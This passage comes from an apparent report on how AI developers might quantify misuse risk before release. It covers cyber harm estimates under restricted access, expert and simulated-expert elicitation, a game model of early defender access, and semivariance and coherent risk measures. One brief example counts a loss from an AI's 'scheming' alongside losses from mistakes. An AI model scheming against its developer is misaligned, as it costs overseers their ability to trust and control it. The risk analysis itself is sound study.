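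| Approved users only | 0.001–0.09 | $0.32 billion | $0.06–0.63 billion |
| Internal use only | about 0 | under $0.01 billion | under $0.01 billion |

Anterola and colleagues build each factor from the share of attackers who get access, how much of the model's ability they can use, how fast they can use it, and how often the developer fails to detect them. They then add an allowance for leaks. For approved users, the factor is 0.001 for the least skilled attackers, who would rarely pass an identity check, and 0.09 for states, which can pose as legitimate customers.

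To keep expected harm below $1 billion a year, a developer would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% of the level under public release. The assumed factors for approved users give a combined figure of about 0.5%, so the true figure could be three times higher before the conclusion changed. Anterola and colleagues treat 1.5% as a target that auditors should test by measuring how often false identities are accepted and how often users evade monitoring. They know of no evidence that any existing scheme meets it.

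Limiting access changes the mix of harm as well as its amount. Under public access, the two lowest tiers cause 73% of the added harm. When only approved users have access, those tiers' share falls to about 45%, and more capable attackers cause most of the remaining harm. Expected harm drops by more than 99%, but what remains leans further towards large attacks, which the $0.32 billion figure alone does not show.

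The factor of 2 for published weights is the crudest of the set. It applies equally to every tier, so it doubles the harm from both password theft and national-scale attacks. A uniform increase seems unlikely, since losing the ability to interrupt attacks should matter most for the largest ones.

### Asking experts for the inputs

Experts could supply better inputs than the guesses of a few researchers. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) show what this involves in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They built nine models of particular kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. To calculate the chance of success, they break an attack into stages from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue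 of hacking tactics, and multiply the chances of getting through each necessary stage.

They first used incident reports and case studies to estimate every quantity for a world without useful AI, and had a cybersecurity expert review each model. No data link an AI model's test scores to the behaviour of criminals, so they approached 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate how the quantities would change with AI. Nine agreed to take part.

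The experts worked on one scenario, ransomware against small businesses. The researchers described AI systems at five levels of ability, each able to solve security tasks up to a given difficulty. The tasks came from Cybench, a public set of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, a public test that uses real software flaws. For each of ten quantities at each level, every expert gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay between the two. They did this separately, discussed their reasons in an online workshop, and then answered again. A full set was 50 such estimates per expert.

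To combine the answers, Murray and colleagues fitted a probability distribution to each one and ran a simulation. In each run, the computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each quantity from that expert's distributions, and multiplies the values. After many runs, the results form a distribution that reflects both each expert's uncertainty and the disagreements between experts.

The average of such a distribution can be far from what most experts believe. If eight experts expect $100 million of extra harm and the ninth expects $10 billion, the combined average is $1.2 billion, twelve times what eight of the nine expect. In the ransomware scenario, a minority of very high values similarly pulled the average of the human experts' combined distribution above at least three quarters of the simulated values. Whether this is a flaw depends on whether the ninth expert knows something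 the others don't, but expected harm gives the high estimate its full weight in both cases.

Collecting 50 estimates from each expert for all nine scenarios would have taken too long, so Murray and colleagues used human experts only for the ransomware scenario. For the other eight, they used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing five different security experts. They also tested the model on the ransomware scenario, where its probabilities differed from the human ones by less than 6% on average. However, its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were often lower, by up to 70%. Because these gaps multiply, the human experts' figure for the total increase in risk was larger, in places by more than a factor of ten.

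### Results and widening uncertainty

In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI available in late 2025 raised expected harm above the baseline, with the largest increase in amateur phishing. An imagined system able to solve every task in both tests raised it considerably further. Murray and colleagues found no consistent pattern as to which attackers gained most. No single one of the four quantities drove the increase in every scenario, so a developer that tracked only the success rate of attacks would miss part of the added harm.

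In the remaining two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, expected harm fell. The simulated experts' rationale was that current AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, which may be true. But Murray and colleagues noticed that the simulated experts' ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which alone lowers the average. Expected harm accounts for rare severe outcomes only if the estimates include them. Suppose the baseline loss from an attack has a 90% chance of being $1 million and a 10% chance of being $100 million, for an average of $10.9 million. If the estimate with AI omits the rare large loss and ranges only from $1 million to $3 million, AI will appear to prevent most of the damage.

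Estimates of total risk became more uncertain as AI became more capable. In nearly all of the nine models, the distribution was wider for current AI than for the baseline, and wider still for the system that could solve everything. As the tasks became harder, the human experts disagreed more about the number of attackers and the damage per attack, but not about the chances of success, perhaps because a probability can't exceed 100%. Their combined distribution also developed a heavier tail. The simulated experts' distribution did not, which is another reason to be wary of using simulated experts for powerful models.

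Expected harm is least reliable for the most capable models, where the release decision matters most. The experts could at least refer to the models of late 2025, but AI systems have since improved. Anterola and colleagues report that they now solve about 93% of Cybench, so one of the two conditions the experts had to imagine is nearly met.

Murray and colleagues assumed that attackers can use the AI without restriction and that defences don't change. Their results therefore need an exposure factor before they apply to any particular form of release, and they probably overstate the harm if defenders adapt. Multiplying the quantities also assumes that they don't influence one another, although more criminals would presumably attempt an attack if it became more profitable.

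The widening distributions show how unsure the experts are about the average harm per year, not how much the harm itself could vary, though readers could easily mistake them for risk curves. If nine experts all knew model B's true probabilities, each would report an expected harm of $100 million, and the combined distribution would be a single spike at that value. It would not show the possible harm of $1 trillion. Murray and colleagues recognise this problem. They suspect that damage per attack has a heavy tail, recommend modelling that tail separately, and suggest that decision-makers may prefer to use the probability of exceeding a stated harm.

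### Biological misuse

Anterola and colleagues use the same formula for biological weapons, with deaths and injuries in place of dollars, but they put no numbers into it and decline to propose a threshold. An analyst can check all three terms against records of real incidents in cybercrime, but there are almost no such records in biology. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that the yearly number of attempts is effectively zero, nobody has observed how often a complete attack succeeds, and the harm per success is hypothetical. Experts can still give estimates, but there are no data to show whose estimates are right.

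Tests of AI systems don't fill the gap. Models already score near the maximum on some tests of knowledge, while the hardest parts of such an attack are physical work and practical skill, for which there are few good tests. Anterola and colleagues looked for a test that covered the whole process, that several organisations had validated, and that current models had not already mastered, but found none. Anthropic's trials, which measure how much its models help people plan, come closest. One model raised participants' scores by a factor of 1.82 and its successor by 1.97, just short of the company's warning level of 2, but Anthropic judged the next model slightly less helpful. The samples were small, so these differences between models could be noise, and outsiders can't repeat the trials.

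*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, by Luca Righetti, who also worked on the $500 billion cybercrime estimate, puts the added harm in the lone-terrorist scenario described earlier at about 10,000 expected deaths a year. In that scenario, AI raises the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.1% to 0.6%. At $10 million per life, the harm would come to $100 billion a year, more than the whole cyber estimate for public access. If AI raised the chance to only 0.11%, the same method would give 200 deaths, or $2 billion, a year. The historical record is not enough to determine which increase is closer to the truth.

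Both positions are defensible, but they have different consequences for a developer that relies on expected harm alone. Leaving a harm out of the sum because it has no number has the same effect as estimating it at zero. A developer that accepts the reasons for giving no biological figure therefore needs a separate rule for biological misuse. Anterola and colleagues sketch a future rule that would require stronger safeguards once experts' estimates implied, at the 90th percentile of simulated cases, that AI had raised the chance of a successful attack by a preset factor, such as two. This rule uses the pessimistic end of the estimates rather than their average.

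### Choosing when to release

The analysis so far assumes that the form of release is fixed and that attackers do not react to it. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models release as a game in which the developer moves first and others respond. The developer has a model that is good at finding software flaws, and chooses how many weeks of exclusive access to give defenders before releasing it to everyone. Zero weeks is an ordinary public release. The developer can also withhold the model from defenders and attackers alike throughout the game.

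A defender and an attacker then race over one or more flaws. The defender has to find the flaw, then write, test and ship a repair, which users install gradually. The attacker has to find the flaw and turn it into a working attack, or work backwards from the repair once it ships. Each side takes one action a week, and a better model makes each action more likely to succeed. Once the attack is ready, the attacker does damage every week in proportion to the share of users who have not installed the repair.

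The developer's payoff is

U = u − c × w,

where u is the defender's expected result, c is the cost of holding the model back for a week, and w is the number of weeks the attacker goes without it. The expected result u is a negative number, made up of the average total damage and a small charge for each action the defender takes. One unit equals the damage that a fully exposed flaw allows in one week.

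Landolt and colleagues used data from the security company Edgescan for the speed at which users install repairs. The average is 63 days, which means that about 11% of users become safe each week. They had no data on the loss from delay, so they tried a range of values and used 0.05 units a week for their main results. For the success rates, they had five simulated security experts, all running on GPT-5.1, read published test results and estimate each model's weekly chance of completing each action.

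Their estimates show why a head start helps the defender. With Mythos Preview, an attacker needs about 7 weeks on average to find a flaw and build an attack, while a defender needs about 10 to ship a repair, so the attacker usually finishes first if both sides get the model at once. If the attacker has only the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, building the attack takes nearly 12 weeks and the defender usually finishes first. Giving both sides a better model barely helps the defender. As the shared model improved from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the defender's result moved only from −13.79 to −13.22, while attacks became more frequent.

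Landolt and colleagues tested how much the answer depended on the estimated success rates. For each of four releases, they drew new rates at random 150 times and solved the game again each time. The table gives their results for a single flaw.

| New model, with the attacker's older model in brackets | Draws in which early access was best | Median head start | Average fall in attack frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
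| o4-mini (GPT-4o) | 87% | 25 weeks | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (o4-mini) | 85% | 19 weeks | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Claude Opus 4.5) | 80% | 11 weeks | 14% |
| Mythos Preview (Claude Opus 4.6) | 95% | 12 weeks | 23% |

With two flaws to race over, the best head start for Mythos Preview doubled to 24 weeks. This head start improved the defender's result by 3.48 units compared with immediate public release, and the penalty for the delay was 24 × 0.05 = 1.2 units. Anthropic did give selected partners early access to the model, and Mozilla used it to find and repair 271 flaws in Firefox before any public release.

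The range of 80% to 95% applies only within the game, so it is not the probability that early access is right in the real world. The draws vary the success rates but not the structure of the game, and the five simulated experts share one underlying model, so they may share its mistakes. In the game, early access also reaches every defender and no attacker. Real programmes reach only some defenders, and Solaiman's warning that approved users may share their access applies to them too. The general finding that a head start helps the side with more steps to complete seems much more reliable than any particular number of weeks.

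The game also values damage by its average. A 1% chance of 100 units counts the same as a certain loss of one unit, so the developer would be indifferent between A and B. Giving severe outcomes extra weight could change the best head start. Suppose that after 12 weeks of early access there is still a 1% chance of 100 units of damage, and that another 12 weeks would halve that chance. The extra weeks would prevent 0.5 units of damage on average but reduce the payoff by 0.6 units in other ways, so the developer should stop at 12 weeks. If it gave such a large loss triple weight, the prevented damage would count as 1.5 units, and it should wait the extra 12 weeks.

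A developer that gives severe harm extra weight might also share the model with fewer early-access partners, or withhold it altogether, if the worst outcome were a leak from an approved user to a capable attacker while most defenders still had no access. Landolt and colleagues could not find this result because their game has no leaks and every flaw does the same weekly damage. Adding severity would also make the game harder to solve. Average damage can be added up week by week, but if each additional unit of harm counts for more than the last, the weight given to another week's damage depends on how much has already occurred, so the calculation has to track past damage.

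## Semivariance

Models A and B have the same expected harm, so a developer that considers B worse needs a measure that gives large harms more than proportional weight. Target semivariance does this by squaring. The developer chooses a target t, the amount of harm above which it starts counting, and calculates

S(t) = E[max(L − t, 0)²].

For each possible outcome, the developer takes the amount by which the harm exceeds the target, or zero if it doesn't, and squares it. It then averages the squares, weighting each by its probability. With t = 0 and harm in billions of dollars, the two models score

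A: 10% × 1² = 0.1

B: 0.01% × 1,000² = 100.

B now looks 1,000 times worse than A. No published framework for releasing AI models appears to use semivariance, so applying it to a release means borrowing from finance and safety engineering.

### From poor returns to large harms

The economist Harry Markowitz proposed in 1952 that investors should balance the average return on their investments against the variance, which is the average squared distance of returns from that average. Variance treats a return ten points above the average as being as risky as one ten points below it, but most investors don't see the two as equally risky. Markowitz therefore devoted a chapter of a 1959 book to semivariance, which counts only the shortfalls.

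According to *Mean-Semivariance Optimization* (Estrada, 2007), Markowitz thought semivariance produced better portfolios, but he still built his analysis on variance, which had the advantage in "cost, convenience, and familiarity". Semivariance calculations took two to four times as much computing time as variance calculations. They also required the joint distribution of all the returns, whereas variance calculations required only averages, variances and covariances. Computing time matters much less now, but semivariance still requires a joint distribution, which is a problem for AI releases too.

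An investor can measure shortfalls from the average return or from a fixed target. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński (1999), in *From stochastic dominance to mean-risk models*, trace the fixed-target version from Markowitz through Porter to Fishburn. Porter worked out its theoretical basis in 1974, and Fishburn's 1977 paper, *Mean-Risk Analysis with Risk Associated with Below-Target Returns*, allowed shortfalls to be raised to powers other than two.

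Changing the sign is enough to turn returns below a target into harm above one. If an investor wants a return of at least 5% and gets 2%, the shortfall is 3 percentage points. Written as losses, the return is −2% and the target is −5%, so the loss exceeds the target by the same 3 points. Insurers already work with losses in this form. *Jackknife Empirical Likelihood Ratio Test for Testing the Equality of Semivariance* (Suresh and Kattumannil, 2024) defines target semivariance for quantities that are never negative, as the average squared excess above a target. It compares the excess to taxable income, since income below the tax-free allowance doesn't affect the tax bill. L is also never negative if the developer counts prevented attacks as benefits rather than subtracting them from L, so the definition applies to it directly.

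### The power n

Replacing the square with any power n gives a family of measures, E[max(L − t, 0)ⁿ]. When n = 1, the measure is the expected excess over the target, which equals expected harm if t = 0. When n = 0, every excess counts as 1 whatever its size, so the measure is the probability of harm, P(L > t), if outcomes at or below the target count as 0.

| n | Measure when t = 0 | Model A | Model B | B compared with A |
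|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Probability of harm | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 1,000 times better |
| 1 | Expected harm | 0.1 | 0.1 | Equal |
| 1.5 | No common name | 0.1 | 3.2 | 32 times worse |
| 2 | Target semivariance | 0.1 | 100 | 1,000 times worse |
| 3 | No common name | 0.1 | 100,000 | 1 million times worse |

There is no mathematical reason to prefer n = 2, and whether to square harm to society is a moral question. Under the invented limits at the end of the section on probability of harm, a harm fifty times as large counted as about a hundred times as bad, which corresponds to n of about 1.2. Squaring would have made it 2,500 times as bad.

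People's choices don't fit a single power either. *Managerial Risk Preferences for Below-Target Returns* (1980) reports on 224 managers from the United States, Canada and Europe. When no possible loss was ruinous, 71% of them were risk-seeking below their target, meaning they would rather gamble on a larger loss than accept a smaller one for certain. In Fishburn's family this corresponds to n below 1. When 75 of the managers faced possible ruinous losses, 64% of them switched to avoiding risk, which corresponds to n above 1. These managers were deciding about returns, not harm to strangers, so their preferences don't show what a developer owes the public. But they do suggest that a single power may fit badly across harms ranging from ordinary fraud to catastrophe.

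B is worse than A for every n above 1 because its expected excess is at least as high as A's at every threshold t, even though the models' risk curves cross. This reason also applies beyond this family. At t = 0, the expected excess is $100 million for both models. At t = $0.5 billion, it is $50 million for A and still almost $100 million for B. Above $1 billion, it is zero for A, while B's declines slowly to zero at $1 trillion.

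Economists call this relation second-degree stochastic dominance. When it holds, anyone who counts each additional billion of harm at least as heavily as the one before will rate B at least as bad as A. Someone who prefers B must therefore think the second billion matters less than the first, or care only about how often harm happens.

Target semivariance is always consistent with this ordering. It is twice the area under the expected-excess curve to the right of the target, so if one model's curve is never below another's, its semivariance can't be smaller. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński prove the equivalent formula for returns, which Porter had shown for continuous distributions. For model B with t = 0, the curve falls in a straight line from 0.1 to zero over a length of 1,000, so the area under it is 50 and the semivariance is 100.

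### Which safeguards lower the score

If a model can cause only one size of harm, h, with probability p, its target semivariance at t = 0 is p × h². A safeguard that halves model B's probability of harm halves its score to 50, while one that halves the severity from $1 trillion to $500 billion cuts the score to 25. Both safeguards reduce expected harm from $100 million to $50 million. Matching the second safeguard's semivariance by reducing probability alone would require cutting the probability by three quarters.

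Semivariance favours safeguards that limit how far an attack can go once it has started. Checking users' identities mainly reduces the number of people who can attempt an attack, but an attacker who passes the check may still do the full damage. Monitoring that detects an attack halfway through and closes the account can reduce the damage. Publishing a model's weights removes the protection that monitoring provides. If publication doubled both the chance and the size of model B's harm, its expected harm would rise fourfold and its semivariance eightfold.

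Squaring can also lead a developer who looks only at semivariance to accept a bad trade. Suppose a change to model B halved the harm from its worst outcome but made that outcome four times as likely. Its semivariance would stay at 100, but its expected harm would double to $200 million.

Semivariance also gives ordinary misuse very little weight. If a model has a 10% chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm through ordinary misuse and a 0.01% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, and both can't happen in the same year, its score is 100.1. Eliminating the first harm lowers the score by 0.1, while reducing the chance of the second from 0.01% to 0.0099% lowers it by 1. The second improvement therefore counts ten times as much, although it prevents $1 million of expected harm a year and the first prevents $100 million.

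A developer can avoid this result by combining the two measures, as Fishburn did for investors when he paired the average return with a measure of shortfalls. For a release, the combined score could be

E[L] + λ × S(0),

where λ is the weight on the squared part. With λ = 0.001 per billion dollars, a certain harm of $1 billion counts as 1.001 and a certain harm of $1 trillion counts as 2,000, twice its proportional share. The first team's work now lowers the score by about 0.1 and the second team's by 0.002, so eliminating the ordinary harm comes first by a factor of 50. Model B still scores 0.2 against A's 0.1. Choosing λ is as much a judgement as choosing n, but it has a concrete meaning, since 1/λ is the size of harm at which the squared part equals the proportional part.

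The choice of target mostly affects the smaller harms. Model A's semivariance falls from 0.1 to 0.025 at t = $0.5 billion and to zero at t = $1 billion, while model B's is still 98 at t = $10 billion. A developer therefore can't hide a catastrophe by raising the target slightly. This is an advantage over the probability of harm, where a small change in the threshold can remove a large harm from the score.

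Errors in the size of the largest harm affect semivariance much more than expected harm. If model B's worst outcome were $2 trillion instead of $1 trillion, its expected harm would double, but its semivariance would rise to 400. If the tail is heavy enough, semivariance is infinite even when expected harm is finite.

### Measuring from the average

Semivariance about the mean replaces the fixed target with the average of L. For models A and B this makes little difference, because both averages are only $100 million. A scores 0.081 and B about 99.98.

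In other cases, semivariance can give a more harmful model a lower risk score. Suppose one model has a 10% chance of doing $10 billion of harm and otherwise does none. Its average harm is $1 billion, so the worst outcome exceeds the average by $9 billion and the score is 10% × 9² = 8.1. Suppose a second model has the same 10% chance of doing $10 billion of harm but otherwise does $5 billion. Its average harm is $5.5 billion, so the worst outcome exceeds the average by $4.5 billion and the score is about 2.0. The second model does at least as much harm as the first in every case, and usually $5 billion more, yet its score is three quarters lower.

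The score falls because the ordinary harm raises the average, and the measure compares the worst harm with that average. In the extreme case, a model certain to do $1 trillion of harm would score zero, because it could never do more harm than its average.

A fixed target avoids this problem. With t = 0, the first model scores 10 and the second 32.5. An outcome's squared excess over a fixed target can't fall when its harm rises, so the average can't fall either. Measuring from the average has some appeal for investors because they already weigh the average return separately. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński argue that an investor who judges a portfolio by its average return should count every outcome below that average as risk. But if a developer reported only the semivariance about the mean, without the mean itself, the report wouldn't show the extra $5 billion.

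### Cox's objection to variance

Louis Anthony Cox's *Why Risk Is Not Variance* (2008) explains why analysts of health and safety risks don't define risk as variance. His argument uses a gamble that pays a fixed prize with probability p and nothing otherwise. Since nobody can lose, a higher p should always be better. But someone who trades off average gain against variance will refuse some of these gambles.

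For instance, suppose a free lottery ticket offers a prize of 10, and a person values each gamble at its average gain minus 0.2 times its variance. With a 10% chance of winning, the average gain is 1 and the variance is 9, so the person values the ticket at 1 − 1.8 = −0.8 and would turn it down. Raising the chance of winning from zero to 10% makes the ticket worth less to them, because the possible gain adds variance.

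The corresponding principle for harm is that a lower chance of a fixed harm should always be better. Semivariance about the mean violates this principle. A chance p of harm h scores p(1 − p)²h², which rises until p reaches one third and then falls. With harm measured in billions of dollars, a 90% chance of $1 billion scores 0.009, the same after rounding as a 0.9% chance. Adding expected harm to the score doesn't reliably fix this. For a harm of $10 billion, the sum is about 18.1 when the chance is one third and 9.9 when it is 90%.

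Target semivariance passes the test for any harm h above the target t, because its score, p × (h − t)², rises steadily with p. It also avoids the problem in Cox's free lottery ticket example, because L leaves out the benefits of a release. A model that could only do good would score zero, however uncertain its benefits were.

Part of the objection does apply when t is above zero. With t = $0.5 billion, a model with a 1% chance of causing $400 million of fraud and a model certain to cause it both score zero. Adding expected harm to the score, as in the combined measure above, solves this because the score then also depends on the probability of harm below the target.

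Cox also notes that safety analysts describe risk by the possible consequences and their probabilities, and that no single score can replace that description. A score of 100 at t = 0 could come from a 0.01% chance of losing $1 trillion (an expected harm of $100 million), a 1% chance of losing $100 billion (an expected harm of $1 billion), or a certain loss of $10 billion. Few people would treat these three cases alike when deciding on a release, so a developer that uses semivariance should also publish the risk curve.

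### Squared dollars and combined risks

Model B's semivariance of 100 squared billions of dollars is hard to interpret, and the number depends on the unit used. In squared millions of dollars, it is 100 million. The square root of the semivariance, called the target semideviation, is in dollars. At t = 0, it is about $0.32 billion for model A and $10 billion for model B. A certain harm of that amount would get the same score as the model.

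The ranking is the same as before, but B now looks 32 times worse than A instead of 1,000 times. Both ratios depend on the measure, so a claim that one release is "1,000 times riskier" means little unless the measure is specified. The square root is also more useful for setting a limit. A limit of $1 billion on the target semideviation at t = 0 would permit a 100% chance of $1 billion in harm, a 1% chance of $10 billion, a 0.01% chance of $100 billion, or a one-in-a-million chance of $1 trillion. People can debate whether those four risks are equally acceptable much more easily than they can debate a limit in squared dollars.

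Squaring also means that a developer can't add up risks assessed by separate teams, as it can with expected harm. For example, if 100 releases like model A each have a semivariance of 0.1 at t = 0, their scores add up to 10. But if the releases fail independently, the semivariance of their total harm is 109, because several failures in one year count for more than the same failures in separate years. If they all fail together, it is 1,000.

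With a target above zero, adding the scores can leave out a risk completely. RobotCorp's two losses of $6 million, one from mistakes and one from scheming, would each score zero against its $10 million limit, even though they total $12 million.

Investors have the same difficulty with portfolios. Estrada gives an example using the American S&P 500 and Japanese Nikkei 225 share indices from 1997 to 2006, counting any year with a negative return as a shortfall. In 1997 the S&P rose 31% and the Nikkei fell 21.2%, so a portfolio of the two with 80% in the S&P gained, while one with only 10% in the S&P lost. Whether 1997 belongs in the calculation therefore depends on the whole portfolio, just as a fraud's contribution to a developer's semivariance depends on what else went wrong that year.

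Estrada's shortcut is to measure each asset's shortfalls separately and then record how often, and by how much, different assets fall short together. On his figures, this gives a semivariance of about 0.0094 for the 80% portfolio, against an exact value of 0.0092, and 0.0195 for the 10% portfolio, against 0.0181. Both estimates overstate the risk. The shortcut can't understate it because it doesn't let one asset's gains cancel another's shortfalls.

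A developer can get an even simpler bound by dividing the target among the causes of harm, calculating each cause's target semideviation against its share, and adding up the results. The semideviation of the total never exceeds that sum. For the 100 releases like model A, the sum is $31.6 billion, whose square is 1,000, exactly the score if they all fail together. If RobotCorp gives mistakes and scheming a target of $5 million each, the two teams report excesses of $1 million each, which add up to the true excess of $2 million. This bound may overstate the risk, perhaps by a lot when the causes are unrelated, but the developer doesn't need to know how they are related.

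### The coherence axioms

In 1999 the mathematician Philippe Artzner and three co-authors proposed four properties that a sensible measure of financial risk should have, and called measures with all four coherent. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient*, restate them in a form that suits harm, where larger numbers are worse:

- Monotonicity: if one release does at least as much harm as another in every possible outcome, its score must be at least as high.
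- Translation invariance: adding a certain $1 billion of harm to every outcome must raise the score by exactly $1 billion.
- Positive homogeneity: doubling the harm in every outcome must double the score, and likewise for any other multiple.
- Subadditivity: the score of two risks together must not exceed the sum of their separate scores.

The table shows how the different versions of semivariance fare.

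| Measure | Monotonicity | Translation invariance | Positive homogeneity | Subadditivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target semivariance | Yes | No | No | No |
| Target semideviation (its square root) | Yes | No | Only if t = 0 | Only if t = 0 |
| Semivariance about the mean | No | No | No | No |
| Upper semideviation (its square root) | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mean plus upper semideviation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

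Model A illustrates most of the failures. Doubling its harm quadruples its target semivariance at t = 0, from 0.1 to 0.4. Two models like A that always fail together also score 0.4, twice the sum of their separate scores. Adding $1 billion of harm to every outcome raises A's score to 1.3, an increase of 1.2 instead of 1. The same addition leaves the semivariance about the mean unchanged, because the mean also rises by $1 billion.

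Luo and colleagues call the semideviation a coherent measure of variability, which is different from a coherent risk measure. Adding the same amount of harm to every outcome must leave a measure of variability unchanged, so it can't satisfy translation invariance, as a coherent risk measure must. A developer that read only that the semideviation is coherent might use it alone and give a score of zero to a model certain to do exactly $1 trillion of harm.

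Adding the mean fixes this. The combined measure is

E[L] + √E[max(L − E[L], 0)²],

which is about $0.38 billion for model A and $10.1 billion for model B. It also ranks correctly the two models that defeated semivariance about the mean. The one that usually does no harm scores about $3.8 billion, and the one that usually does $5 billion of harm scores about $6.9 billion.

Three of the four axioms are easy to check. If every outcome rises by $1 billion, the mean rises by $1 billion and the semideviation stays the same. If every harm doubles, the mean and the semideviation both double. When two risks are combined, their means add up exactly, and the semideviation of the total is at most the sum of the separate semideviations, by the triangle inequality.

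To show monotonicity, suppose a safeguard reduces the harm in some outcomes and increases it in none, and that the average reduction is d. The mean then falls by d. Since no outcome's harm increases, no outcome's excess over the mean can grow by more than d, so the semideviation can't rise by more than d either. The total of the mean and the semideviation therefore can't rise.

This argument works because the semideviation has a weight of 1. With a weight of 2, a 90% chance of $1 billion of harm would score $1.09 billion, while a certain $1 billion would score $1 billion. A developer therefore can't express more caution simply by raising the weight above 1. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński prove that any weight up to 1 also respects second-degree stochastic dominance.

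*Data-Driven Games with Coherent Risk Measures* (Gangwani and Sinha, 2026) uses an earlier theorem that, under mild technical conditions, every coherent measure equals the expected value under the worst distribution in some set around the original estimate. This interpretation is useful when the probabilities are uncertain. Model B's mean plus upper semideviation, $10.1 billion, is the expected harm if the chance of $1 trillion in harm were 1.01% instead of 0.01%. Model A's, $0.38 billion, is the expected harm if its chance of harm were 38% instead of 10%. The measure thus behaves like an expected harm with a safety margin on the probabilities, and the margin is proportionally far wider for the rarer harm.

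The margin applies only to outcomes already in the estimate. The alternative distributions can change the probabilities of these outcomes but can't add new ones, so a catastrophe that the analysts gave zero probability still doesn't affect the measured risk.

A measure can fail the axioms and still be suitable for measuring harm to society. Translation invariance makes sense for a bank because its risk score can represent the reserve it needs, and a bank that expects to lose an extra $1 billion needs $1 billion more in reserve. A developer can't set aside a reserve against an epidemic in the same way. Subadditivity is also doubtful where harms overwhelm the same defences. Two attacks on hospitals in one week may do more damage than the same attacks a year apart. If L doesn't already include that extra damage, a measure may be more accurate if it scores the two attacks together above the sum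 of their separate scores.

The two approaches differ on the axiom of positive homogeneity. Any coherent measure rates a certain harm of $1 trillion exactly 1,000 times as bad as a certain harm of $1 billion, whereas target semivariance would rate it a million times as bad. The mean plus upper semideviation penalises B because its harm is uncertain and lies far above its average, while target semivariance penalises B because the harm is large. A developer has a reason to prefer the fixed target if it worries about the size of the harm itself, and the coherent version if it wants a dollar figure that stays consistent when it adds, scales or compares risks.

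Under both versions, halving the severity of a harm lowers the measured risk more than halving its probability, though the size of the difference varies. Halving the size of model B's harm halves its mean plus upper semideviation, from $10.1 billion to about $5.05 billion. Halving the probability reduces it only to about $7.1 billion.

### Downside risk in games

The release game in *The Oracle's Gambit* valued damage by its average. Slumbers, Evans and colleagues (2024), in *Downside Risk-Aware Equilibria for Strategic Decision-Making*, put Fishburn's family of measures into games. Each player maximises

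expected reward − γ × downside risk,

where γ sets how much the player dislikes risk. The downside risk depends on how far rewards fall below a threshold, raised to a chosen power. At the resulting equilibrium, no player can improve their own balance of reward and risk by changing strategy alone. The researchers prove that an equilibrium exists in any game with finitely many players and actions.

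They compared it with an earlier equilibrium that uses variance, in an artificial game with 100 actions, a game between two investors, and a game between firms choosing which products to offer. Over the range of expected rewards that both methods reached, downside risk under the new equilibrium was 80% lower in the artificial game, 77% lower for the investors and 7% lower for the firms.

The design of the comparison favours their method, because the method minimises the quantity they use to judge the results. The results for the players who minimised variance are more informative. As these players became more risk-averse, their variance fell but their downside risk rose. In the investment game, they settled on portfolios whose returns varied little but were mostly below the threshold. Similarly, the semivariance about the mean gave the better score to the model that usually does $5 billion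 of harm.

Applying this to a release would take further work, because the games last a single round, while the race in *The Oracle's Gambit* lasts for weeks. Slumbers and colleagues leave games that unfold over time to future research and suggest that reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error, could solve them. The form of the measure might affect how well this works. When Luo and colleagues trained software agents to avoid widely varying results, measures based on variance made learning unstable, while the semideviation was competitive with the better alternatives.

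Gangwani and Sinha study games in which players use coherent risk measures, including one that combines the mean with a semideviation whose deviations are not squared. The players don't know the true distribution of payoffs and work from samples. An equilibrium always exists, but it is harder to compute than in ordinary games because a player's score for mixing two actions is not the average of the scores for each.

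In one of Gangwani and Sinha's examples, an action yields 1 in one state of the world and 0 in the other, a second action yields the reverse, and the states are equally likely. If the player gives the semideviation full weight, each action alone scores 0.25, but choosing between them by tossing a coin scores 0.5. The coin helps because they average over the player's own randomness before applying the risk measure, so the mixture yields 0.5 in both states. A developer that tossed a coin over whether to release model B would not be protected this way, because if the coin led it to release the model, the full $1 trillion loss would still be possible.

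## Whether very large harms deserve more than proportional weight

Suppose one technology kills 1,000 people in 1,000 separate incidents and another kills 1,000 in a single incident. If an analyst squares the number of deaths in each incident and adds the results, the first technology scores 1,000 × 1² = 1,000 and the second scores 1,000² = 1,000,000. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, contrasts a major explosion with a thousand separate traffic deaths to explain why some safety limits are stricter for large accidents.

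Target semivariance squares L, the total harm over a year, so the timing of deaths affects the score. A thousand separate deaths in one year score 1,000,000, the same as a single disaster that kills 1,000 people. The measure distinguishes the two technologies only if the separate deaths fall in different years. The nearest equivalent for a release decision is a choice between a model that is certain to kill one person a year and a model with a 0.1% chance each year of killing 1,000. Both have an expected harm of one death a year, but the average of L squared is 1 for the first model and 1,000 for the second.

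The natural starting point is to weight every death equally, because someone who dies in a disaster loses as much as someone who dies alone. If the score is instead the square of the number of deaths in an incident, the first death adds 1 and the thousandth adds 1,999. Suppose the same money could either prevent 50 single-death incidents or eliminate a 1% chance of one incident with 1,000 deaths. The first option saves 50 lives and the second saves 10 on average, yet under squaring the first scores 50 and the second scores 10,000. Anyone who recommends the second option has to explain what justifies 40 more expected deaths.

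### The case for extra weight

Some harms are irreversible, but that alone gives no reason to treat one large incident as worse than many small ones. Although a bank can refund stolen money and a company can rebuild its network, nobody can revive the dead or call back a new pathogen once it circulates widely. But a thousand deaths are equally irreversible whether they happen in one incident or in a thousand separate ones.

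A better reason is that very large harms damage the ability to recover. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* points out that a major accident can overwhelm the emergency services, which lowers the victims' chances of survival. A neighbourhood or workplace can also lose so many people that it can no longer cope.

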